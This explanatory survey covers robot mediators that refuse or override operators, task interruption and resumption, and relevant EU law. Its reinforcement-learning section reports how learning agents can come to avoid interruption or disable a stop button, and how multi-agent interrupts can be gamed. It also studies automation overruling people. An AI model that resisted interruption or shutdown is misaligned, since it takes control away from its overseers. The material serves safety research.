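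The operator of a distant robot usually cannot reach the machinery by hand, so a software lockout may leave them no other way to act. A designer who wants the operator to be able to bypass the lockout has to build in a way to do it.

### Detecting the mistake in time

From the late 1980s, researchers in military aviation considered a "safety net" for the pilots of fast jets, who can black out under high acceleration or lose their sense of which way is up. The system would monitor the pilot, take control if the pilot became partly or fully incapacitated, and give it back when the pilot recovered. Taylor and colleagues report that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". Operators accepted the idea only guardedly, doubting that the monitoring would be reliable and that the system's actions would make tactical sense on a mission.

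It addressed spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion, which accounted for 20.2% of the US Air Force's most serious class of accidents between 1991 and 2000. These disorientation accidents killed 60 people and cost more than $1.4 billion. Taylor and colleagues present those totals as the potential saving, but automation would have to prevent every such accident to achieve it.

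A computer that takes control from an unconscious pilot is not overruling a decision. Taylor and colleagues also propose that the computer should take over from pilots who know they are disoriented but cannot recover. The most dangerous case is a pilot who does not know they are disoriented. For example, an aircraft that is nose-down and accelerating can feel level to a pilot looking down at a map. An override would help most in this case, but it is also hardest to impose, because the pilot sees no reason to give up control and may fight the computer for it.

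It is also hard to tell when such a pilot needs help. The Cognitive Cockpit's monitoring software was designed to combine the aircraft's attitude and speed, the pilot's use of the map display, and brain activity that suggests a heavy visual workload. But a busy pilot who is diving on purpose could produce the same signs.

Many parts of the safety net did enter service, including ground-proximity warnings and collision avoidance. These can work from the aircraft's height, speed and surroundings, without a judgement about the pilot's state of mind. Similarly, a robot's mediator has a much stronger basis for blocking a command when the robot is about to hit something than when the operator seems confused.

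The Cognitive Cockpit kept authority with the pilot and relied on contracts agreed in advance. This answers part of the objection to the safety net. If a pilot decides before take-off that the computer may level the aircraft after a blackout, the computer is carrying out the pilot's own decision. But the agreement does not cover false alarms, because the pilot never agreed to lose control while fully alert.

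Researchers have long disagreed about whether the human or the automation should have final authority when there is no time to discuss a decision. Jiang and Odom contrast Billings, whose principles for aviation automation gave it to the human, with Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, who argued that the automation must have it in time-critical situations. The argument for automation is convincing where a person could not react in time anyway, but the automation can act in time and still make the wrong decision.

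### What a wrong refusal costs

Whether the mediator or the operator should prevail should depend on how often the mediator is right when it blocks a command and what happens when it is wrong, rather than on how many mistakes each makes. In a hypothetical example, operators give 100,000 commands, 100 of which would do serious harm. The mediator blocks 95% of the harmful commands and 1% of the sound ones, so it stops 95 harmful commands and 999 sound ones.

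| Commands | Blocked | Allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Sound (99,900) | 999 | 98,901 |

The mediator makes 1,004 mistakes to the operators' 100, and 91% of its refusals are wrong. It may still be worth having. Let p be the probability that a blocked command really was harmful, H the harm it would have done, and R the harm done by blocking a sound command. Refusing is better than obeying if:

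p × H > (1 − p) × R

Here p is 95/1,094, or about 0.087, so refusing reduces expected harm if H is more than about 10.5 times R. This condition easily holds when a needless refusal makes a robot wait a minute at a door but the wrong action could run someone over. In a life-support emergency, blocking the right action could be as deadly as allowing the wrong one. H and R would then be about equal, and the mediator would have to be right in more than half of its refusals to reduce expected harm.

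The argument therefore does not need the fourth premise in the form given above. A mediator can be useful even if it makes more mistakes than the operator, as long as the consequences are minor. Serious mistakes can make it dangerous even if it makes fewer than the operator.

Letting the operator override a refusal reduces the harm of wrong refusals, since an operator who was right loses only the time it takes to insist. Levy and Granot went further and wanted an off switch for the restraint their agent placed on operators, because they thought it crucial that operators have full control over their tool. But the inexperienced operators whom the restraint was meant to stop could also switch it off.

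A restraint with an off switch can still catch slips. An operator who has selected the wrong valve will probably notice when the mediator refuses to open it. But the restraint will not stop someone who is confident and mistaken, such as a pilot who is wrongly sure the aircraft is level. Switching off the whole restraint is riskier than overriding one refusal, because an operator who turns it off to force one valve has no protection when operating the next one.

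The case for refusing is strongest when the mediator has information that the operator lacks. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which argues for AI teammates that sometimes disobey, uses the example of a guide dog trained to ignore a clearly unsafe command. The dog can see traffic that its handler cannot. A mediator is in a similar position if it has laser readings from a smoke-filled corridor, but not if it relies on the same camera picture as the operator.

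### Search robots that take control

Taking control goes further than refusing, because the robot then does something the operator did not choose. Jiang and Odom studied when a search robot should take control. Jiang had earlier worked with Arkin on the strict definition of mixed initiative.

One mediator treats a search for disaster victims as a trade-off between examining the area around the robot and moving on to a new one. At each step, it estimates how much of the surrounding area the robot's camera has covered, whether the robot has found a victim, and whether the operator is examining the area or moving on. It then follows the operator's command or takes control, according to a policy calculated in advance to maximise a reward for finding victims. When it takes control, it drives the robot towards the largest boundary between explored and unexplored ground.

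Jiang and Odom tested the software with simulated operators in a simulated area of about 60 by 60 metres that contained ten victims. The robot had no map and no information about the number or location of the victims. Over thirty runs, they compared plain teleoperation with a version in which the robot could take control.

| Simulated operator | How it steered | Effect of letting the robot take control |
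| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | In random directions | Better search (p = 0.0025) |
| Intermediate | Like the novice half the time and the expert the other half | Better search (p = 0.027) |
| Expert | Straight to the victims, whose locations it had | No significant difference (p = 0.565) |

The robot took control most often from the novice and rarely from the expert, although none of its inputs identified the operator. But random steering is easy to improve on, and no real operator knows the victims' locations at the start. The simulated operators could not resent losing control, and Jiang and Odom left trust to later work. Like EMICS, the software has no information about why an operator keeps the robot in one place, so it might drive the robot away from a spot where the operator had heard tapping under the rubble.

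Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested the question with people who steered a robot across a frozen lake in a computer game, on an eight-by-eight grid. Falling into a hole reduced the score and sent the robot back to the start. Both the person and the robot sometimes misjudged which squares were slippery, and fog hid parts of the lake from the person.

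The robot could block a move or replace it with its own, with or without an explanation. It intervened when it expected a move to lead to a hole, a slippery square or a much longer route, but allowed the move if the person kept insisting. The analysis covered 29 people, who played two rounds with each style and two without help.

All four styles scored significantly better than no help, and taking control scored highest. But most participants' first choice was the robot that blocked moves and explained why, and their last was the robot that took control without explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to the score. People may therefore prefer a mediator that performs somewhat worse but leaves the next move to them.

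In a second experiment, with 25 people in the analysis, the robot estimated how likely each person was to go along with it and chose its interventions accordingly. This approach scored better than the fixed rule, and 68% of participants liked it best. Natarajan and colleagues also built a version of the same software that tried to lower the score. It kept people from the goal, even though they could see the board and choose their own moves. Giving software the power to overrule people is therefore dangerous if its goal is wrong or an attacker can change it.

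*I call shotgun!* gives some support to letting the robot lead. More than 100 novices used a real robot to search for and detect targets. They did better when the robot drove and the person gave occasional directions than when the person drove and the robot helped. This is evidence about who should normally drive, not about who should win a disagreement.

### Driverless cars that may decline advice

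Driverless cars already overrule people on public roads. When a car encounters something unusual, it can request help from a remote person, but its driving software may decline the advice. That software also controls the car, so there is no separate mediator, but the problem of whose judgement should prevail is the same.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) described the result as a patchwork of safety practices. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Five other companies describe similar limits in their letters.

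| Company | What the remote person may do | What the vehicle's software may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Act on it only when it finds a safe way |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes | Reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Decline to proceed if it detects a risk |
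| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Override input that could create a risk |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive slowly | Grant or withhold direct control, and limit its speed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Reject advice |

May Mobility's arrangement is close to a change of authority bounds. An operator's approval can allow the vehicle to go outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, but the onboard software must still check the manoeuvre before carrying it out.

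A good reason to let the vehicle refuse a path is that the path may no longer be clear when the agent's advice arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The agent also needs time to look and reply, so the total delay is seconds. A cyclist can enter the path in that time, as in a video described in Waymo's letter, where the car waits for the cyclist before taking the suggested route.

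Refusal is less useful when the car requests help because its software cannot interpret the scene. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on such a case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a question to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

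Waymo designs its software to refuse paths that are unsafe in current conditions. In this case, the agent's wrong answer left the software without the fact that made driving on unsafe. A stricter rule requiring a second agent to agree before the car passed a possible school bus might have helped. The car was empty, so waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm.

Bad advice was only part of the problem. Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the school year began, and in December 2025 Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

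Standing still is not always the safe choice either. A car that refuses to move may be blocking an ambulance or sitting in a fast lane. Tesla's letter says a remote operator may take direct control once everything else has failed, but only at 2 miles per hour or less. If the driving software grants access, the operator can then drive at up to 10 miles per hour. These limits protect against a careless or malicious operator, but a fault in the software that grants access could keep out an operator trying to rescue the car. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

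### What European law requires

European law protects the human power to stop a machine more firmly than the power to command it. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the new machinery law, applies from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, it requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor the machine remotely. This function must alert the supervisor to present or impending dangers that require intervention, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

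Through the supervisory function, the supervisor may only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. The supervisor must also be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices must be working. In effect, the regulation requires a lockout when either condition is not met. If the inspection robot's cameras failed and the operator had no other view of the area, the mediator would have to refuse a remote start. Driving the robot to a leak by joystick goes beyond the supervisory function, so the plant would presumably have to provide it as a separate mode.

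Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The software may therefore influence how the robot stops, but it may not prevent the operator from stopping it.

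Article 14 does not forbid a mediator from refusing other commands. But if the mediator is itself a high-risk AI system, its refusals are presumably outputs that the overseer must be able to override. A lockout that the overseer cannot override would then need a strong justification, such as the pilot having lost consciousness. A mediator that only follows rules written by its programmers may not count as an AI system under the Act.

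As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should therefore check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 dates.

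## Interrupting a running task

An interrupt is a command that suspends a running task so that the robot can stop, do something else or hand control to the operator. European law protects the operator's power to stop a robot, but a stop can come at a bad moment. If the inspection robot freezes while turning a valve, the valve stays half open. The mediator therefore needs to determine which of these three actions the operator wants, and what condition the robot and the plant will be in afterwards.

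*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) treats interruption as a design problem of its own, using the example of a delivery vehicle in a factory. A stop button would be enough for a worker who has just dropped a contact lens and needs the vehicle to stop at once. People would need other commands to call the vehicle back after loading the wrong package, or to send it by the ramp behind another building when emergency work blocks its usual route.

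### Four kinds of interrupt

| Interrupt | What the robot does | What it leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Stops but keeps the task | A half-done task, with the robot's place in it on record |
| Abort | Stops and drops the task | Half-done work, and no plan to finish it |
| Takeover | Follows the operator's controls | A half-done task, plus whatever the operator changes by hand |
| Redirection | Starts a different task | An old task to suspend or cancel, and a robot that starts the new one from an unusual position |

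Pausing and aborting look the same from outside because the robot stops either way, so a rescue-robot interface from the Technical University of Darmstadt has separate commands for them. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) explains that one command pauses and resumes a mission, while another stops it and resets its state. Two more commands skip the current task or go back to the previous one. The operator has to halt the mission before changing it. If the inspection robot had the same commands, an operator who chose "stop" instead of "pause" after 27 gauges would lose the robot's place in the round.

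When a person redirects a robot, someone also has to decide what happens to the old task. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes how CoBot, a mobile service robot, handled this. A person could stop the robot and ask what it was doing, cancel its task, insert a new task to do immediately, or schedule one for after the current task. Scheduling is best for anything that can wait, because the robot finishes its current task first.

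### Reaching a safe state

Stopping a robot's motors is safe only if the robot and its surroundings are safe while it stands still. An arm that freezes while holding a pipe keeps the pipe above anyone underneath, and an arm that loses power may drop it. A fast-moving arm needs time to slow down, and braking hard can shake a load loose or tip over a robot on wheels. A robot that stops while turning a valve may leave it half open, with water still flowing. Harel and colleagues mention a passenger who urgently asks a driverless car to stop where there is no safe place to get out. The car has to keep driving until it reaches one.

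Operators therefore need both an emergency stop, for when any further movement could hurt someone, and an ordinary interrupt that gives the robot time to finish safely. The emergency stop should not depend on the mediator. The Darmstadt interface has an on-screen emergency stop, but its signal travels through ordinary robot software and a standard network, so Fabian and von Stryk recommend it only for non-critical situations. The hardware emergency stops report their state to the same software but work independently of it.

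For an ordinary interrupt, the mediator has three jobs:

1. **Bring the robot to a safe state.** The designer has to define this state for each action in advance. The robot might put a pipe down, or close a drain valve completely. For a cooling valve, the safe position may be open.
2. **Record the task's state.** The record should include the steps the robot has finished, what it is holding, the position of anything it has moved, and who interrupted it. The mediator should complete the record after the robot reaches the safe state, because getting there may change some of these things.
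3. **Confirm to the operator.** One message should acknowledge the command and give the expected delay, and another should report that the robot has stopped. Without the first, an operator who sees the arm still moving may think the command failed. Without the second, someone may walk up to the robot too early.

The same precautions apply when a robot interrupts its own work to ask for help. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) points out that a robot holding an unstable object may have to reach a safe checkpoint before it asks. The software must also tie the answer to the state from which the robot will resume. If the operator says "go ahead" while the robot is holding a pipe, that answer may be wrong once the robot has put the pipe down.

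### NASA's rule for suspending a task

*The Human-Robot Interaction Operating System* (Fong, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006) describes NASA software for teams of astronauts and robots. Its programs assign tasks, pass on requests and choose who should answer them. If a person asks a robot for help, the robot suspends its task, helps, and then resumes.

In one example, two astronauts and a robot attach panels to a frame while a rover called K-10 inspects the welds. One astronaut has trouble aligning a panel and asks for a light on one corner. The software chooses K-10, which continues its inspection until it reaches a breakpoint. K-10 then suspends the inspection and takes requests from that astronaut until she releases the rover.

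A breakpoint is a point at which at least one of these conditions holds:

- The robot could resume the task without any saved information about its state.
- The task cannot continue because of a failure or error.
- The robot has no task.

The first condition makes the mediator's record much simpler. A robot that stops only between inspections does not need to remember half an inspection. The price is a delay, which can be longer than the average step suggests. If the steps between breakpoints last L₁, L₂ and so on, and requests arrive at random times, the average wait is:

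(L₁² + L₂² + …) / 2(L₁ + L₂ + …)

Suppose a robot repeats nine steps of 10 seconds and one of 110 seconds, and can be interrupted only between steps. The average step takes 20 seconds, but an interruption request waits 32.5 seconds on average, because more than half of all requests arrive during the long step. If the designer can split that step into eleven steps of 10 seconds, the average wait falls to 5 seconds.

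Only one person can interrupt a robot at a time. While K-10 is helping one astronaut, a second has to wait until it is available. This prevents conflicting orders and keeps suspended tasks from accumulating. However, the rule as Fong and colleagues state it makes no exception for urgent requests. An astronaut with a torn suit would have to wait while K-10 helped another astronaut with a crooked panel, unless another robot was free. The rule suits requests for help, but anyone near a robot should be able to use the emergency stop at any time.

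If the K-10 robot cannot judge a weld, it sends a picture to an astronaut inside the habitat. She can request manual control, wait for K-10 to suspend its work, steer its camera for a better view, and then return control. The manual controls work only after a request, so that the robot can suspend its work in an orderly way. This procedure suits weld inspection but not an emergency takeover.

Suspending a task can also hold up the rest of the team. The software did not give K-10's unfinished inspection to another robot, although Fong and colleagues suggested adding this ability. Their paper presents the design and an example, but no measurements of how long people waited for help or how often the robots resumed correctly.

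### Interrupting the person

Robots and mediators also interrupt people. An interrupted robot has to stop at its next breakpoint, but a person can finish what they are doing or ignore the request. When K-10 sends a question, NASA's software chooses a person based partly on how busy each one is, notifies them that a request is waiting, and lets them decide when to respond. If the question is urgent and that person doesn't answer, the software tries the next one.

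NASA designed the Ariel agents as go-betweens for the engineers at its water-recovery plant. The agents were meant to include a service for handling interruptions, which would have decided when and how intrusively to interrupt an engineer, helped the engineer keep track of several unfinished jobs, and told the automated planner what had happened to the interrupted job. Martin and colleagues wanted the service to translate three words that people use for interrupted jobs (delayed, deferred and suspended) into changes to the planner's goals and its record of completed tasks.

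The 2003 prototype did not include this service. A translation might look like this:

| What the engineer calls the job | What that could mean | Possible change to the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed | It has not started, but will today | Keep the goal and move the start time |
| Deferred | It will have to wait for another day | Remove the goal from today's plan and add it to a later one |
| Suspended | It has started but is unfinished | Keep the goal, mark the job as partly complete and plan only the remaining work |

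If the planner handled a suspended membrane replacement as a delayed one, it would schedule the whole job again and might treat the unit as still working. A mediator can usually get a robot's progress from its software, but it may have to interrupt an engineer again to ask how far they have got.

### Robots that learn from being stopped

A robot that keeps learning while it works may also learn from interrupts. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring the highest total reward. If interrupts reduce that total, the robot may learn to avoid the places where people interrupt it, or even disable the stop button.

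*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor jobs therefore earn 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. By protecting the robot from rain, the person has accidentally changed its priorities.

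Orseau and Armstrong's solution starts by treating an interrupt as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of a feature of its surroundings. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. During an interrupt, the robot follows a separate interruption policy, π_INT, such as "stop moving" or "back away from the edge". Its overall behaviour is:

INT(π) = θ I π_INT + (1 − θ I) π

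I is the probability that the current situation triggers an interrupt, and θ is the probability that the robot obeys it. The robot is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and interrupt policy π_INT, θ can be raised towards 1 in a way that eventually makes the robot's own policy π as good as the best policy for a world without interrupts. The robot then obeys interrupts but otherwise acts as if no more will come.

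Whether a robot meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of values Q(s, a). Each value estimates the total reward from taking action a in situation s and continuing from there, with rewards counting less by a factor γ for each step into the future. After every step, the method moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

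- **Q-learning:** r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new situation. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, even if an interrupt forced it.

An example that uses the rewards from Orseau and Armstrong's paper shows the difference. Suppose the inspection robot is in a corridor. At each step there, it can stay and read a gauge for 0.9 points or enter the pump hall for 1 point. Each further step in the hall earns 1 point, but half the time the operator instead sends the robot back to the corridor, which earns 0 points. Let the discount factor γ be 0.5. Without interrupts, the hall would be worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 points and the corridor 1.8, so the robot should enter the hall.

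When the robot enters the hall and the operator sends it back, Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the best action in the hall is still worth 2. Sarsa's estimate for the forced return eventually reaches 0.9, so its target for entering is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. When the operator leaves the robot alone, Sarsa's target is 1.82. Its estimate for entering the hall settles at 1.63, the average of these two targets.

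| Choice in the corridor | Q-learning's final estimate | Sarsa's final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the pump hall | **2.00** | 1.63 |
| Stay and read a gauge | 1.90 | **1.80** |

The robot using Q-learning keeps entering the hall, while the one using Sarsa learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes Sarsa. During an interrupt, the update target should use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

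### What the proof assumes

The proof for Q-learning relies on these conditions:

- There is a finite number of situations, and the robot can get from any of them to any other.
- The rewards have upper and lower limits, and correctly describe the task.
- The robot tries every action in every situation again and again without end, while its random experiments become rarer.
- The learning rate shrinks, but slowly enough for the robot to correct early mistakes.

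A physical robot can break the first condition by falling down a staircase. The third condition is more awkward because it requires the robot to ignore some interrupts while it learns. If the robot always obeyed an interrupt at the door of the pump hall, it would never learn the hall's value, so θ has to start below 1.

One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/√n, where θ is the probability that the robot obeys an interrupt, n is the number of times it has been in that situation, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores one interrupt in ten after 100 visits, and one in a thousand after a million. A smaller c makes it obey more often but slows its exploration. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such schedules are slow to allow for an operator who tries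 to interrupt at every step, so θ could rise faster in practice. An emergency stop, however, must work every time, so it has to override the learning scheme completely, and the proof may then fail wherever the stop is always triggered.

The result also covers only one learner. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore learn to follow too closely, since that keeps both cars moving fast. This can happen even if each car uses a method that is safely interruptible on its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose that the cars detect interrupts and leave the affected experiences out of their learning. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted experiences can introduce its own bias, so the choice of what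 to delete needs a proof, which El Mhamdi and colleagues provide for their method.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. They single out policy search, which adjusts the robot's behaviour directly instead of learning a table of values. Many current robots learn from recorded demonstrations before they start work, so interrupts cannot change their learned behaviour unless developers later train them further on records of their work.

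Safe interruptibility also gives the robot no reason to prepare for a stop. If someone shuts a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down its load beforehand, but it won't if it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interrupts may need a completely different solution. In the meantime, a mediator could give the robot a task that ends at 1:55 with its gripper empty.

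### Breaking in by voice

Since 2025, several research teams have built robots that people can interrupt by speaking. These robots all use vision-language-action models (VLAs), and they differ mainly in how much software has to work before the robot stops.

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) gives interruptions the shortest route to the robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with limited use of their own arms, who often cannot push it away. A small detector on a laptop listens all the time for "stop" and "pause" and sends them straight to the arm's controller, without using the network or a large model. For other requests, a language model fills in a form, and a rule-based program checks the form before the VLA can act on it. The program also rejects new tasks while an interruption is active.

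*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot that runs two copies of the same model. One controls the body while the other listens. If the listening copy recognises a stop command, it produces a special code that ends the first copy's action and halts the robot. Training the model to do this raised its rate of correct responses to emergency stop commands in a test from 0% to 100%. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model that handles sound, images, speech and movement in one-second blocks, and replies "Action Cancelled" when someone interrupts it.

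| System | What handles the stop command | Successful stops | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiao and Cossovich: wheelchair arm | A small word detector | 20 of 20 | Median of 0.21 seconds from the end of the word to the last movement |
| Liu and colleagues: humanoid | A second copy of the model | 30 of 30 | No stopping time given; spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average |
| Wang and colleagues: simulated arm | The model that also moves the arm | 94.3% | A command may wait up to a second for the next block |

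An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel about 5 centimetres in 0.21 seconds. But the perfect scores come from small tests. Twenty successes out of twenty are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and thirty out of thirty with up to about 10%. Xiao and Cossovich's tests involved members of their laboratory, and a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review.

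False stops matter too. Wang and colleagues' model always carried on correctly when people asked it general questions or said nothing. Xiao and Cossovich tested whether their system ignored remarks meant for someone else, but do not report how often their always-on detector stops the arm by mistake. For example, the arm might stop when a carer tells a dog to stop, which is annoying but usually safer than missing a real command.

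The operator's reaction time adds to the machine's delay. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) measured how long 33 people took to say "stop" when a robot made a mistake. They had to work out what the robot was doing and recognise the mistake before they could respond. A display that shows the robot's next move early could save more time than software that detects the stop command faster.

A quick stop also does not guarantee a safe state. The wheelchair arm can bring a cup to the user's mouth, and if it freezes while the cup is tilted, the drink may keep pouring. After the halt, the mediator might have to offer a second movement, such as levelling the cup and backing away.

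### Giving a learned robot a new task

Redirecting a robot takes longer than stopping it, because the software has to interpret the new request. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), the robot took about 30 seconds to start acting on an instruction. One model needed 17.7 seconds to choose an action, and another needed about 13 seconds to check it. Models that skip the lengthy reasoning could respond in a few seconds but were less reliable. A robot that may be doing the wrong thing should therefore stop before working out the new task.

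Some systems wait for a natural break before changing course. Hi Robot (2025) accepts corrections during a task but, according to Liu and colleagues, applies them only after the current small step. This is similar to a breakpoint in NASA's system, and in both cases a long step delays the correction.

A robot that understands a new request may still be unable to carry it out from where it has stopped. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a learned policy has mostly practised tasks from their usual starting positions, so a robot with its arm halfway to the wrong object is in a situation outside its training. The paper's solution is for the robot to retrace its movements before starting the new task. It runs its past movement commands in reverse order and in the opposite direction, with its gripper open.

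Interruption has been tested in simulation with two learned policies. In these tests, a user changed the request shortly after the robot started, asking for a different task or a different object.

| Policy and change | Success with only a new instruction | Success after undoing first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-WAM, new task | 7% | 91% |
| Fast-WAM, new object | 71% | 100% |
| Cosmos Policy, new task | 20% | 100% |
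| Cosmos Policy, new object | 47% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues' humanoid also retraces its movements before starting a new task. It switched tasks in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, the model misclassified the new order as conversation and replied without changing the robot's task.

Retracing a movement restores the arm's position but does not undo what the arm has done, so a valve it has half opened stays half open. Zhang and colleagues' robot opens its gripper before it reverses. This is harmless when it is holding a carton of milk just above a simulated table, but would be dangerous if it were holding a pipe above a walkway. Someone may also have stepped behind the robot and blocked its way back. A mediator should therefore allow the robot to reverse automatically only when its gripper is empty and its path is clear, and should keep a separate list of what the robot has already changed.

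## Returning the robot to its task

Restarting a suspended task is harder than stopping it. A robot needs an accurate picture of its current surroundings to stop safely, but to resume it also has to find out what changed while somebody else was in control. The person who made the changes may not have noticed all of them.

Kortenkamp and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the person forgets a step the robot relies on, such as securing a fastener. More often, the person does the job but leaves a tool at a slightly different angle than the robot expects. Either way, the robot's model of the world and the task is no longer accurate.

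Suppose the inspection robot had read 27 of its 40 gauges when the operator drove it to a leak. The operator used the robot's arm to push a hose aside and close a valve, then sent the robot back to its round. The mediator's record of the pause gives the next gauge correctly, but it still shows the valve open and the hose out of the robot's way. If gauge 28 now shows low pressure, the robot may report a fault when the only cause is the closed valve.

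### The misplaced fire extinguisher

Kortenkamp and colleagues worked through an example of a robot resuming its task on their simulated space station. The robot had to pick up a light and stow it in a pouch. The person wanted to control the pick-up and leave the rest to the robot.

1. The robot's left arm was already at the light. The software told the person to grasp the light and began watching for the sensor event that signals a left-arm grasp.
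2. The person commanded the right arm by mistake. That arm was next to a fire extinguisher, so it grasped the extinguisher.
3. The software kept waiting, because the left arm had not grasped anything.
4. The person saw the mistake and commanded the left arm. The software detected the event it was waiting for and went on to the next step.
5. The software asked who should move the arm. The person chose "robot takes over", and the robot stowed the light.
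6. The right arm was still holding the extinguisher. The person told the robot to empty that arm, and it put the extinguisher in the pouch too.

The robot could obey the last order because its memory already contained the extinguisher's new location. Programmers had written a special version of the grasp procedure for when a person does the grasping. This version visually scanned the other arms the person could have used.

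The software waited for one specific event, which kept the robot from resuming too early. If the software had only checked whether the person had finished a grasp, the robot would have tried to stow a light it was not holding. But the event only confirmed that the intended step had happened. The scans found the unintended step because a programmer had predicted that someone might use the wrong arm. If the person had knocked a panel loose instead, this procedure would not have checked for it.

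The robot put the extinguisher in the pouch because that was its preferred place for anything that was not a tool. Its memory was correct, but an astronaut who needed the extinguisher in a fire would look for it where it used to be. A mediator should therefore update the robot and also tell people what has moved.

### A procedure for resuming

The 1997 paper contains the parts of a general procedure, which begins while the person is still in control, because the robot has to keep monitoring as the person works. Kortenkamp and colleagues made this easy by separating the skills that act from the skills that detect events, so a person could take over the grasping while the grasp detector kept running. Sometimes the robot needs a different sensor. For example, if a device's electrical switch is disabled and the person has to flip a manual one, the robot can watch through a camera.

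At the handover, the robot rechecks only what the person's actions are likely to have changed. After a grasp, it verifies the state of every arm but does not inspect the whole station. A full scan would catch more, but it takes time and computing power, and running one after every brief correction would make the robot slow to work with.

The person then reports changes that the robot cannot sense, such as how tight a bolt is. This is difficult because people may not realise what they need to tell the robot. In the extinguisher example, the display showed the robot's list of tasks but not the updates to its memory, so the person could not easily check whether the robot had registered the extinguisher. Kortenkamp and colleagues recommend showing people what the robot currently believes. They also suggest that the software base its questions on each manual step's conditions for success. If the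 step was to secure a fastener, it would ask whether the fastener is secure.

Finally, the robot replans. It works out which steps the person has already done, which remain and which it has to repeat. In 1997 this was still a proposal. The team had worked only on the middle, sequencing layer of the robot's software, and programmers had to write every recovery in advance. From that experience, they drew up seven requirements for the layer:

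1. Both the planner and the user can change the level of autonomy.
2. They can change it while a sequence is running.
3. Sequences contain extra sensing steps and questions that look for changes the person made by accident.
4. The software recognises when a sequence has failed and has special methods for asking the person to step in.
5. Periodic checks update the robot's memory with changes that the current task gave no reason to expect.
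6. When the level of autonomy changes, the software accepts facts from the person.
7. The user can release a group of tasks for the robot to do without further questions, and can insert points at which the software asks whether to change the level.

The periodic checks make up for what the programmers didn't foresee. A check could eventually detect the loose panel, though perhaps not before the robot had bumped into it.

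Finzi and Orlandini's *A Mixed-Initiative Approach to Human-Robot Interaction in Rescue Scenarios* describes DORO, a wheeled rescue robot with automatic replanning. Its software plans for about half a second, acts for about half a second, and then compares the robot's state with the plan. It treats the operator's actions as outside events. If the operator has skipped or added a task, the software detects the mismatch at the start of the next cycle and proposes a way to recover. In an emergency, it immediately puts the robot on standby instead of replanning.

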